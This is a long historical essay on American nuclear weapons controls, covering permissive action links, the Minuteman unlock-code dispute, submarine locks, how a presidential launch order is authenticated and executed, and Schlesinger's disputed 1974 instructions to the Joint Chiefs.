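### The inspection of 1960

American officials worried about unauthorised use of nuclear weapons before anyone had built a coded lock. In October 1958 Fred Iklé and others at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked closely with the Air Force, finished a study of the risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation. Air Defense Command's *Bomarc and Nuclear Armament 1951-1963* cites the study when discussing the remote chance that a nuclear accident could start a war. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates the lock's arrival to 1960. Sandia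 was the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons-engineering laboratory.

Much of the pressure for a lock came from Congress. In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and their advisers visited 15 nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Chet Holifield, the chairman, described what they found at a closed session nearly two years later (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). The United States had technical custody of the weapons, as the law required, but in practice it was "just a token custody". He particularly criticized the arrangements for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert, which stood on the runway with American bombs aboard while the host country provided the security.

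The Department of Defense maintained that it had custody as long as taking a weapon without permission would require "an act of force". This did not reassure Holifield, who feared such an act. He mentioned unstable governments, Communist infiltration and a "Colonel's Revolt", in which officers of an allied army would seize the weapons on their own base.

Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, suggested an electronic device with a master control that Americans would hold. In an early version, two custodians connected a decoder to the weapon by cable and entered a four-digit code split between them. The committee recommended such devices in its report to the president. The Commission's laboratories told the committee they could have the devices ready quite quickly.

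### Wiesner's five alternatives

President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what it would take to put locks on the weapons in Europe. Wiesner's answer, dated 29 May 1962, is attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

1. protecting a weapon from "an individual psychotic"
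2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
3. preventing American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during high tension or combat
4. making sure that an organised group or a foreign power could not use a weapon it had seized by force

He thought existing measures already met the first aim, at least in part. No lock then available could fully achieve the fourth, which would need a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. None of the four aims concerns an order from the president.

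The equipment was fairly crude. Most bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. On some older bombs, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug. The plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no device to propose for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to carry to the front.

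He gave Kennedy five programmes to choose from.

| Alternative | Weapons to be locked | Total cost | Estimated completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| III | All weapons for allied forces | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
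| IV | As III, plus weapons for American forces under NATO, except those based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| V | As IV, plus American weapons in Britain and on carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

The first three programmes cover only weapons that allied crews would fire, while the last two add weapons in American hands. The full fifth programme cost $13.2 million more than the third, so more than half its cost was for locks to restrain American forces.

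Kennedy chose the fifth alternative on 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160). He also ordered urgent research on better locks. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority. That November, Kennedy (1963) was still asking for a summary of the procedures that went with the locks.

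The Joint Committee, which had promoted the idea, thought he had gone too far. Holifield wanted locks as protection against saboteurs and foreign seizure, and saw no need for them on American ships, where they might cause "operational obstruction or delay". He complained that the administration was too attached to treating all NATO forces alike. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed with him, and warned that American forces could be left with unusable weapons if an explosion destroyed the headquarters holding the code.

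This was the always/never dilemma again, and poor communications made the objection serious. At one base, the inspectors had found that the only link to NATO's supreme commander in Paris was the commercial and local telephone system. Wiesner replied that a headquarters able to send an order to fire could send the lock's number by the same route. That is convincing for forces that wait for an order, but it does not help a commander who is using predelegated authority because no order can reach him. Wiesner also proposed that the president could release the numbers to the American custodians in the field if circumstances demanded it, though this would leave the weapons no better protected than they had been without locks, as well as just as ready for use.

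### How the lock works

The lock blocks the circuits that arm the weapon until it receives the code. It is separate from the warhead's flight sensors, so neither a correct code nor a real flight can substitute for the other. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the coding equipment for early versions plugged into the lock on the warhead. Later bombs could receive the code from a controller in the cockpit.

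The first electromechanical locks had a single four-digit code. A later type, designed for the Lance missile, had six codes of six digits each, and any one of the codes would allow arming. With several codes, a headquarters can unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, reports that recent codes have six or twelve digits, and that a weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong codes are entered.

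The limit on guesses is as important as the length of the code. Four digits give 10,000 possible codes and six give 1,000,000. Without a limit, someone who tries every code will eventually find the right one, and a longer code only delays this. If the code is random, finding it takes about 5,000 attempts on average with four digits and 500,000 with six.

With a limit, most attempts fail for good. If there are N possible codes and the weapon allows n different guesses, the chance of success is n/N. The real limit is not public, but suppose it is five:

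- With four digits the chance is 5 in 10,000, or 1 in 2,000.
- With six digits it is 5 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 200,000.
- With twelve digits it is 1 in 200 billion.

If the lock accepts any of six different six-digit codes, the chance is six times as high, about 1 in 33,000. This added risk is small compared with the benefit of being able to unlock weapons in groups.

These locks work only if the codes are secret, so how the codes are stored matters as much as the design of the lock. Wiesner wrote that the numbers could be held "at any echelon of command", down to the custodial officer beside the weapon. Bellovin writes that air bases have the codes in encrypted form, and suggests that the launch order could contain the key to decrypt them. A base could then have everything it needed except that short key. For Minuteman missiles, F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*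 says that the National Security Agency, which makes the government's codes, and Strategic Command provide the codes for unlocking and launching.

Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a lock to removing a patient's tonsils "from the wrong end". The early locks were easier to bypass. The simplest, which Sandia developed for the Jupiter missiles, would have delayed a skilled intruder by a few hours. That might have been enough time for American forces to arrive or for the president to find out what was happening.

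### Slow and uneven installation

According to Bellovin, the armed forces disliked the locks because officers resented the implication that the country could not trust its own military and feared that a lock would make weapons less reliable. The mistrust had some basis. A senior officer who had served under General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964, recalled worrying that Power "was not stable" and could launch the force under certain conditions.

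The generals came to accept locks on tactical weapons because locked weapons could be deployed closer to the front. If Soviet troops captured one, they would have trouble using it. The locks were meant to tighten control, but they also made it easier to spread weapons out.

Installation took much longer than Wiesner had estimated. In 1974, ten years after the latest completion date he had given, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks. That year the army and air force of one of those countries apparently confronted each other over American nuclear weapons, a situation similar to Holifield's example of the colonels. As late as 1981, half the locks were mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had recommended only as a stopgap.

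NSAM 160 applied only to weapons for NATO, not to the Minuteman missiles in silos across the United States, which could destroy far more. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the missiles until a feasibility report was ready.

### Eight zeros

The Minuteman missiles did get locks, but these prevent the missile from accepting a launch command, whereas the lock on a bomb prevents arming. A crew must "enable" the missile before turning the launch keys.

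Bruce Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and, according to the National Park Service, worked underground as a launch officer for ten missiles, with backup responsibility for forty more. He later claimed that the secret unlocking code had been 00000000 and that every crew knew it. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Blair as writing that Strategic Air Command had quietly chosen the zeros "in order to circumvent this safeguard". When Blair told Robert McNamara, who had considered the locks essential as secretary of defense, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

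The claim spread widely in 2013, and Congress asked for an explanation. The Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. According to the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force added that enabling and launching are separate processes, that the launch command must come from two separate control centres, and that the centres do not store the codes.

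Blair (2015) responded by citing Air Force manuals. The edition in force in 1973 shows a panel with eight thumbwheel switches and instructs crews to keep them at 00000000 "under normal conditions". This alone proves little, because a lock can show zeros while idle, but the wartime checklist in the same manual has no step for entering any other number. A crew member only turned a switch to "enable". The 1978 edition adds a step for inserting an unlock code.

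Between those editions, Strategic Air Command changed the equipment. Its official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, says the command needed to end each control centre's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code" from the centre. The new panels would enable a missile only after the crew received a code in the launch order.

Blair's account is more convincing. The Air Force's description of codes kept outside the control centres fits the years after 1977, and Blair says its reply did not mention the change. The Air Force may have had a narrow definition of "code" in mind when it denied using zeros, but its own history shows that the crews had whatever they needed to unlock the missiles. Because they did not have to guess the eight-digit code, its 100 million possible combinations gave no protection.

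One unbalanced officer still could not start a war, because the two-person rule applied and a launch needed a second control centre. But these safeguards depended on other launch officers, and a large enough group of them could have fired missiles without orders from their superiors. Blair calls the new panels the first technical obstacle to such a launch.

Strategic Air Command made the change to save money. It wanted to use fewer launch officers, who would have to work more often, and proposed letting one of them sleep during a shift. That meant relaxing the two-person rule, so the command needed a technical substitute. Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along.

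### Submarines

Missile submarines had no equivalent lock until the 1990s. There was a reasonable case for leaving them out. No allied army or terrorist group could easily seize a submarine at sea, as Holifield had argued about ships in general. An attack might also cut a crew off from its commanders just when the missiles were needed for retaliation.

Sending a code to a submerged submarine was also difficult. According to Bellovin, the extremely low-frequency radio signals that reach deep water carry one bit a minute. Six random digits contain about 20 bits, so they would take about 20 minutes to send, and twelve digits would take about 40. A submarine closer to the surface can receive faster signals, but coming up makes it easier to find.

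The remaining risk came from the crew, because the submarine carried everything they needed to launch. For decades the country relied on their discipline and on the need for many of them to cooperate in a launch.

In 1992 an advisory committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, reviewed the safeguards against unauthorised launch. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) reports that the committee studied coded devices for weapons at sea, among other measures. The threat of a massive surprise attack had by then virtually disappeared, which weakened the main argument against such devices. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release, September 22, 1994* recommended coded devices on every nuclear weapon system, including submarines, by 1997. NTI dates the completion of the work on missile submarines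 to 1996 or 1997, and Knight-Boyle to 1997, 35 years after NSAM 160. Until the work was complete, she notes, a crew that had lost contact with its commanders still had the technical ability to launch.

### Who holds the code

A coded lock stops only people who do not have the code. If the custodial officer at an allied base had kept the code himself, the lock would have stopped a thief who could not force him to reveal it, but not the officer and a few accomplices. If a distant headquarters holds the code, nobody at the base can arm the weapon without outside help, whether American guards, allied pilots or intruders.

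Each move of the code up the chain of command protects against more people, but the lock would be of little use against the military's senior leaders if they acted together. They could probably still get the codes, because Strategic Command and the National Security Agency both belong to the Department of Defense.

Coded locks do not prevent a launch ordered by the president. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes the purpose of such measures as preventing the deliberate arming, launch or release of weapons "except when directed by competent authority". Under sole authority, that authority is the president, and the people who have the codes must release them on the president's order. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that the American system concentrates on preventing unauthorised use before the president has authorised anything,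 and that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike.

The locks strengthened the president's position, since officers who once had everything they needed to fire now had to wait for a code from higher command. A president still depends on people to carry out an order, and any of them might refuse, but they could have refused without a lock.

A coded lock would restrain a president only if someone with the right to refuse held the code or part of it. That person would have to be outside the chain of command and safe from immediate dismissal. The British officers who held the Thor missile keys met both conditions, but the Atomic Energy Commission's custodians did not.

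The technology is probably not the main obstacle. Bellovin notes that many cryptographic methods exist for sharing control, and that engineers built a prototype lock using public-key cryptography in the late 1980s, though the government never deployed it. The rule for combining the shares would need care, because if the president were one of three keyholders and any two could unlock a weapon, the other two could do so without the president. Requiring the president and at least one other keyholder would avoid this.

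More keyholders do not help if they all answer to the same person. In 1971 the United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union, which declined it. Bellovin describes a Soviet system that divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. The three could watch one another, but they all served the same leadership.

The arrangement would also require that the armed forces keep no spare copy of the outsider's code. Bellovin writes that the locks accept commands to change their codes, so the outsider would need to control those changes too. Otherwise, a president could order technicians to install new codes that the outsider did not have. The arrangement would have to cover every weapon, or the president could use the ones it left out.

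All this would reduce readiness. An enemy could try to kill the outside keyholder as well as the president, and a submarine crew would have to receive both approvals. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, accepts that the existing launch procedure has "important virtues", but argues that only major changes could constrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause. Few governments have tried such checks. Wellerstein (2020) finds that in practically every nuclear-armed state, the head of state alone appears to have the authority to order nuclear use.

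## How a presidential launch order is carried out

A president's order to use nuclear weapons goes to a command centre, normally the one at the Pentagon, which sends it on to crews in underground bunkers, submarines and aircraft. At several points, officers check that the order came from the president and that the message is genuine and complete, but no step requires any of them to agree with it. The five functions that the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy gave the command system do not include reviewing the president's decision. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists them as warning of an attack, planning, holding conferences for the president, receiving and carrying out the president's orders, and managing the forces.

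Much of the detail is secret. The public accounts rely heavily on former officers, and they disagree in places.

### Options prepared in advance

Planners do most of the work on a nuclear strike long before anyone orders it. Each president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails, or keeps the previous president's guidance. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn this into more detailed instructions. Military planners then choose targets and assign weapons to them, and lawyers review the results against the law of armed conflict. According to Knight-Boyle, the finished options go into a "black book", which Strategic Command keeps up to date. If Russia dismantled some missile silos, for instance, the planners would take them off the target list.

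A military aide, who always stays close to the president, carries the book in a briefcase called the "football". Since Jimmy Carter asked for something simpler, it has included a short list of options, which one of Bill Clinton's aides compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. Knight-Boyle writes that the briefcase also holds secure communications equipment, but Blair says it contains only plans.

A president can ask for a strike that is not among the prepared options. Planners could design a small one fairly quickly, with a faster legal review, but a new strike with hundreds of weapons would take too long to plan in a crisis. Blair estimates that a new option would take hours to days, compared with minutes for a prepared one. Lawyers have judged that a prepared option could be lawful in certain circumstances, but they cannot have judged the actual circumstances in which a president might choose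 it.

### From a warning to a decision

If another country launches missiles at the United States, satellites detect the heat of their engines almost at once. Ground radars can pick up long-range missiles about ten minutes after launch, depending on where they came from. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the warning system compares two sources based on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, before it reports an attack to the president and military leaders. Blair says warning crews have three minutes after the first reports to give a preliminary judgement on whether North America is under attack.

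An attack reported at this stage may not be real, and the warning system has been wrong before. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, once received a call in the middle of the night reporting 220 Soviet missiles. A second call put the number at 2,200. He was preparing to call Carter when he learned that it was a false alarm, which Blair attributes to a defective computer chip.

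The warning leads to an emergency conference on secure lines. Officers normally bring in more senior people step by step, but in a massive surprise attack they would probably connect the president immediately. The head of Strategic Command describes the options. Once the president wants to discuss a nuclear strike, the Pentagon's command centre convenes a more formal decision conference to settle, authenticate and pass on an order. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman would take part to authenticate the order and ensure the president was "fully informed" of its implications.

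The closest thing to a check on the quality of the decision is the president being fully informed, which depends on advisers being on the line and the president listening to them. Blair writes that in exercises and real missile alerts in the decade before 2018, notice often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, leaving only the president and the head of Strategic Command. When advisers do join, the president may ask all, some or none of them for their views.

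The secretary of defense has no special part in the decision to launch. *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (Wellerstein, 2017) cites a 2015 Air Force doctrine paper in which the order goes from the president, through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to the military commanders and then to the forces. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, confirmed to Wellerstein and his colleagues that the secretary is not in this chain and that the secretary's objection would have no legal or practical force.

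The usual estimate is that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond to an apparent attack. Blair puts it at six minutes or less in some cases, after a briefing that might last only 30 seconds. He calls the pressure to approve retaliation in that time "jamming" the president. The warning system tries to get two independent kinds of evidence that an attack is under way, but the president alone decides how to respond and may do so before the second kind arrives.

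### Proving who gave the order

When the president chooses an option, officers at the command centre ask for proof of identity. The president replies with a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", and the officers compare it with their own, which takes a few seconds. Knight-Boyle reports that a machine at the National Security Agency generates a new random code each day.

A matching code does not show whether the president is well, has understood the warning or has a good reason to attack. The officers can judge some of this from the conversation, but their judgment does not affect whether the code matches.

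The command centre then turns the order into an emergency action message, a coded message to the crews. It is reportedly about 150 characters long and contains the number of the strike plan, the time to launch, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle says the centre could send it within about one minute of the president's order, while Blair estimates a couple of minutes. Strategic Command's centre in Nebraska or a command aircraft can send the message if an attack has destroyed the Pentagon.

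The Pentagon's command centre and its alternates hold the codes used in the launch message, and the crews have matching codes in their safes. A crew can therefore confirm only that the message came from a centre with the right codes. Blair points out that the crews then assume the president gave the order. Only the people at the centre have checked the president's identity, and everyone further down the chain relies on that check.

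### What the crews check

A Minuteman missile crew consists of two officers in an underground control centre. When a message arrives by voice, they copy it onto a printed template. They check that every part is present and valid for that type of message, and can ask for a repeat if anything is missing or garbled. They then compare its codes with a sealed document. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016), an appendix to a University of Arkansas Press history of the missile, records an old saying among crews that if the site cook brings an emergency action message with lunch, and it is complete and authenticates, the crew acts on it.

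The launch keys and authentication documents are in a small red box with two combination locks, one for each officer, so neither can open it alone. After opening it, the officers enter the number of the strike plan and use the codes in the message to unlock the missiles. Each then takes a key to a separate console. The two key switches are 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, too far for one person to turn both at once.

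Lewis and Tertrais (2019) explain in *Pressing the Button* that the two-person rule divides the physical ability to launch among several people to make an unauthorized launch less likely. On a missile submarine, for example, a launch reportedly takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. Blair describes the rule as forbidding control by any single person "other than the president".

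The crews practise until their responses are automatic. Trainees complete 25 to 30 simulator sessions before they reach their base, and the Air Force tests working crews on war orders at least once a month. General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a written statement that senior leaders had to resolve any legal concerns on the crews' behalf, so that the crews could trust that an order reaching them was lawful.

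Minuteman missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after a crew receives the order. Blair estimates that as many as 400 could be in the air within five minutes of the president's decision. Submarines need about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch. Bombers are much slower, because in peacetime they carry no nuclear weapons. Loading the bombers takes 12 to 24 hours, and the flight to the borders of a target country takes about eight more.

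### Why two votes are enough

Five crews control each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles. When both officers in a crew turn their keys, they send a launch "vote", which can apply to any number of the squadron's missiles, according to the Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. Two votes from different crews launch the missiles, so the launch can proceed even if the other three crews refuse.

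Suppose each crew independently refuses with probability r. The crews block the launch if all five refuse, which has probability r^5, or if exactly four do. Any one of the five could be the crew that votes, so the probability of exactly four refusals is 5r^4(1 − r). The total is:

r^5 + 5r^4(1 − r)

If each crew has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance of blocking one squadron's launch is about 0.05%, or roughly 1 in 2,200. The chance rises to 18.75% if each crew is as likely to refuse as to obey, and to one half if each has about a 69% chance of refusing. A force of 400 missiles would fill eight squadrons. If each crew has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all eight squadrons would fail to launch is less than 1 in 600,000.

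A crew needs both its officers to vote for a launch, so four officers could block the squadron if each belonged to a different crew. Knight-Boyle writes that a launch would go ahead even if six officers refused, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. Needing both officers makes the system slightly easier to stop than the number of crews suggests. If each officer independently has a 5% chance of refusing, there is nearly a 10% chance that a crew won't vote to launch.

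An Air Force officer quoted by F.E. Warren Air Force Base explains that requiring a second crew prevents one control centre from "going rogue", while having several crews allows the others to override one that tries to block an authorised launch. The number of votes required sets the balance between these two dangers, which together form the always/never dilemma.

The table shows how the balance would change under other rules. It assumes that each crew has a 10% chance of refusing a valid order and, separately, a 1 in 1,000 chance of voting for a launch nobody ordered. It also assumes that rogue crews have the unlock codes. The probabilities are illustrative, not estimates of how real crews would behave.

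| Votes required out of five | Chance that refusals block a valid order | Chance of a launch nobody ordered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001% | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 0.05% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 8% | 1 in 200 billion |
| 5 | 41% | 1 in a million billion |

Requiring votes from two crews instead of one makes a rogue launch about 500 times less likely and hardly affects a valid one. If all five crews had to vote for a launch, any one of them could block it by refusing, and an enemy could disable the squadron by destroying one control centre. Requiring two votes is sensible for someone who trusts the source of the orders and worries about the crews, but someone who worried about the source might want to require more.

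The assumption that the crews decide independently matters a great deal. All five receive the same message and have had the same training, so a doubt that occurs to one may occur to all. If there were a 10% chance that all five would refuse together, and they otherwise all obeyed, the launch would be about 200 times more likely to be blocked than if they decided independently. Crews would probably have a little context for judging an order, since they attend a briefing on world events before each shift and have had television underground since the 1970s, though Knight-Boyle thinks they would have effectively none. They might notice that an order had come on a quiet day, but they would not know what the president had been told.

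The Air Force also tries to keep the chance of refusal low. Its reliability programme screens out both people who might launch without orders and those "less likely to turn keys when ordered". Major Harold Hering, training as a launch officer in the 1970s, asked how he could know that an order from the president was legal, considered and sane. Unsatisfied with the answers, he kept asking, and the Air Force removed him from the service, as Wellerstein recounts. If enough crews refused anyway, the missiles could be set to accept radio commands from an aircraft with its own launch crew.

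### When the president calls first

Peter Feaver, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, distinguishes cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. The procedure was built around the first case, when missiles are on their way and there are only minutes to respond. The president can also start it without any warning of an attack. The steps are then much the same, but the people who receive the order have time to ask about it because no missiles are on their way.

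Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would first have called his own operations centre to find out why the president was asking about nuclear weapons. He would then have considered whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. If not, he would have wanted to talk to the president. He thought an officer who receives such an order should say "we need more information" rather than simply refuse. The command centre would probably also call an emergency conference of senior officials. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Chiefs' planning staff, likewise says that a president cannot start a nuclear war on a whim.

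People who know the system well predict, reasonably, that the military would not carry out a launch order without question. Kehler told senators in 2017 that the military "does not blindly follow orders" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). Air University's *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization* goes further, arguing that a president is in effect asking the military to act, and that it will do so only if the order is legal and properly evaluated. Officers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders. But questioning an order can delay it without cancelling it, and a president who answers the questions and repeats the order still has the authority to give it.

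Much would depend on who answered the call. A one-star general or admiral heads the operations cell at the Pentagon's command centre, but Blair says the ranking officer on duty is normally a colonel. He also says the centre sends the order directly to the crews and to Strategic Command at the same time. If Strategic Command's commander had not been in the conference, he could only send a message to stop the launch, and it would almost certainly arrive too late. The Air Force doctrine that Wellerstein found puts the commanders between the chairman and the forces, which would give them more chance to intervene. It is unclear from public sources which description is right. The difference matters because Kehler's questions would help only if somebody asked them before the order went out.

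Kehler could not imagine senior officers carrying out an illegal order without objection, but he conceded it was theoretically possible. Wellerstein expects the military would somehow avoid carrying out an obviously deranged order. He worries more about a rash or ill-advised order issued in the correct form, and argues that hoping the system will fail to work as intended is not a real check.

Some of the delay would come from the forces themselves. Blair writes that submarines would surface to confirm an order that arrived without an earlier rise in alert. Lewis and Tertrais mention a captain who said he would insist on confirmation and a justification for a launch order in peacetime. Bombers would have to be loaded first. A president who wanted to launch quickly could use the Minuteman missiles instead, since their crews are always ready and have no comparable reason to wait.

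These obstacles are weakest in wartime. The forces would already be on alert, with bombers loaded and submarine captains expecting orders. An order would also pass Kehler's test more easily, because a war with a nuclear-armed country readily counts as an extreme circumstance that involves vital interests. Lewis and Tertrais think even a completely irrational order might be followed during a crisis. Weaver is not very worried about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day, but says there is not "much protection against the president being erratic in a war".

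## Officials who intervened informally: Nixon in 1974 and Trump in 2021

By his own account, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger gave instructions in Richard Nixon's last weeks as president that the armed forces were not to act on White House orders that bypassed him. In January 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the Capitol, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reminded the officers who handle launch orders that the procedure included him. Both men relied on officers to telephone before acting, and neither changed the law or the technical controls on the weapons. Neither president is known to have given an order that would have tested whether the officers would make that call.

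### How the 1974 story came out

About two weeks after Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974, newspapers reported that Schlesinger had told the Joint Chiefs to inform him at once of any order from the White House and to take no action without his approval. According to *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, part of an official Department of Defense history, President Gerald Ford was stunned to learn that the source was Schlesinger himself, who had talked to reporters at a lunch.

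The fear behind these reports was mainly about troops. According to History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*, the reports cited an unnamed senior Pentagon official, who said Schlesinger worried that Nixon or his aides might bypass the Pentagon and order military units to block the constitutional process. Schlesinger had therefore asked General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to watch for orders to units from any source.

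Ford wrote in his 1979 memoir that it was "inexcusable" for a secretary of defense to suggest that commanders might join in illegal action. He was objecting to what Schlesinger had told the press, so his comment does little to establish what Schlesinger had told Brown. In 1983 the reporter Seymour Hersh re-examined the transition from Nixon to Ford in *The Atlantic*. The Christian Science Monitor reported his claim that Nixon had telephoned Ford and threatened him to get a pardon, which is a separate dispute.

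Schlesinger gave the Pentagon's historians his own version in November 1991. He said that any White House order "that came in other than through me" was to go straight to him, and that nobody was to act on it. He did not apologise for the instruction, which he had meant to protect the chain of command.

Taylor, in an article for Warfare History Network, gathers the recollections of others involved and dates Schlesinger's meeting with Brown to July 1974. Schlesinger had heard from Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the previous head of the Navy, that Nixon had sounded out the Joint Chiefs at Christmas about military support to keep him in power. Schlesinger was particularly uneasy about General Robert Cushman, the commandant of the Marine Corps, who had worked for Nixon in the 1950s and might have agreed to send Marines to the White House. The Army would then have had to confront them, which Schlesinger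 thought would have been "a bloody mess".

Brown later said that the secretary had a responsibility to raise such matters. Admiral James Holloway, Zumwalt's successor, remembered that Brown's hands were shaking as he read his notes of the conversation to the other chiefs. Holloway recalled that the secretary wanted the chiefs to promise that nobody would carry out any order unless all of them agreed.

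### Which orders, and whose agreement

These accounts differ on what Schlesinger asked for. In *After Trump*, Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith and former White House counsel Bob Bauer describe two versions, which Goldsmith quotes in Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*. In one, the chairman had to check with Schlesinger before executing the president's military orders. In the other, commanders had to check with either Schlesinger or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear launch order. They add that the historical record "remains contested".

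| Account | Orders covered | Who had to approve | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newspapers, August 1974 | All White House orders | Schlesinger | Department of Defense |
| Schlesinger, 1991 | White House orders that bypassed him | Schlesinger | Department of Defense |
| Holloway's recollection | All orders | Every member of the Joint Chiefs | Taylor |
| *After Trump*, military orders | The president's military orders | Schlesinger | Executive Functions |
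| *After Trump*, nuclear orders | Nuclear launch orders | Schlesinger or Kissinger | Executive Functions |

The differences matter legally. Orders to troops already had to pass from the president through the secretary of defense, so in Schlesinger's 1991 version he did little more than tell officers to follow that route. The newspapers' version gave him a veto, and Holloway's gave one to each of the chiefs, who were uniformed officers. The nuclear version gave one to the secretary of state, who had no place in the military chain of command.

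The nuclear version of the Schlesinger story has the weakest support. In their quoted recollections, Schlesinger, Brown and Holloway all talked about orders in general or about troops, not specifically about nuclear weapons. "Any order" would include a launch order if read literally, and Schlesinger had a reason to think about one. In the spring of 1974, Joseph Laitin, a budget office spokesman, was in the White House basement when Nixon came running down the stairs, wild-eyed, and knocked him off balance. Laitin telephoned Schlesinger to ask whether the president could order the use of atomic weapons without going through him. Schlesinger hung up without answering. Taylor takes this account from Anthony Summers's biography of Nixon, and it shows at most that someone had asked Schlesinger the question.

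No written instruction has surfaced. History News Network, which rejects the whole story as untrue, cites the surviving messages. On 8 August, Brown advised commanders to be more vigilant. Two messages went out the next day over Schlesinger's name, one passing on Ford's confidence in the armed forces and the other promising Ford their loyalty. Interviewed about these messages more than ten years later, Admiral Thomas Moorer, Brown's predecessor, called Schlesinger's message "ridiculous", and General Bruce Palmer, who had led a major command in Florida, found it insulting. But they were objecting to a routine message about loyalty. Moorer had already left the chairmanship and Palmer was not one of the Joint Chiefs, so neither would necessarily have known what Schlesinger had said to Brown in private.

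The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History* says most historians believe Schlesinger, and suggests that nobody would have written down such orders. That could explain why there might be no document, but there would also be none if the story were false. History News Network says that no official has supported Schlesinger's account. The quotations from Brown and Holloway contradict this if they are genuine, but Taylor gives no source for most of them.

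Schlesinger probably spoke to Brown about White House orders. He told much the same story for 25 years, and telling it in 1974 hurt his standing with President Ford, who fired him the following year. It is much less certain whether he asked to be informed of such orders or claimed a veto over them, and there is no good evidence that he gave separate instructions about nuclear weapons.

The official record of the nuclear handover does not settle this. According to the *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian, Ford received a briefing on the nuclear war plan the afternoon he took office. He also sent Schlesinger a memorandum putting into effect emergency instructions for using nuclear weapons, under procedures dating from Eisenhower. These instructions were presumably a later version of the predelegation orders. If Nixon had left similar permissions in force, a rule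 about White House orders would not have applied to commanders acting on those permissions.

Somebody also seems to have separated Nixon from the "football", the briefcase with the strike options, before his term ended. Coffee or Die quotes the journalist Garrett Graff, who wrote that the briefcase stayed at the White House with Ford when Nixon boarded his helicopter on 9 August. Nixon was in the air by the time Ford took the oath at noon. Between boarding and noon, Nixon had the sole right to order a nuclear strike but not the usual means. Reagan was in a similar position when his card went missing in 1981.

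### The alert of October 1973

Ten months before the resignation, Schlesinger and a few other officials raised the alert level of American forces around the world while Nixon slept. Another chapter of the Department of Defense's official history, *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, describes that night almost hour by hour.

Israel had surrounded an Egyptian army near the Suez Canal, despite a cease-fire. At 9.35 p.m. on 24 October, the Soviet ambassador read Kissinger a letter from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the cease-fire together, and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise have to consider acting alone.

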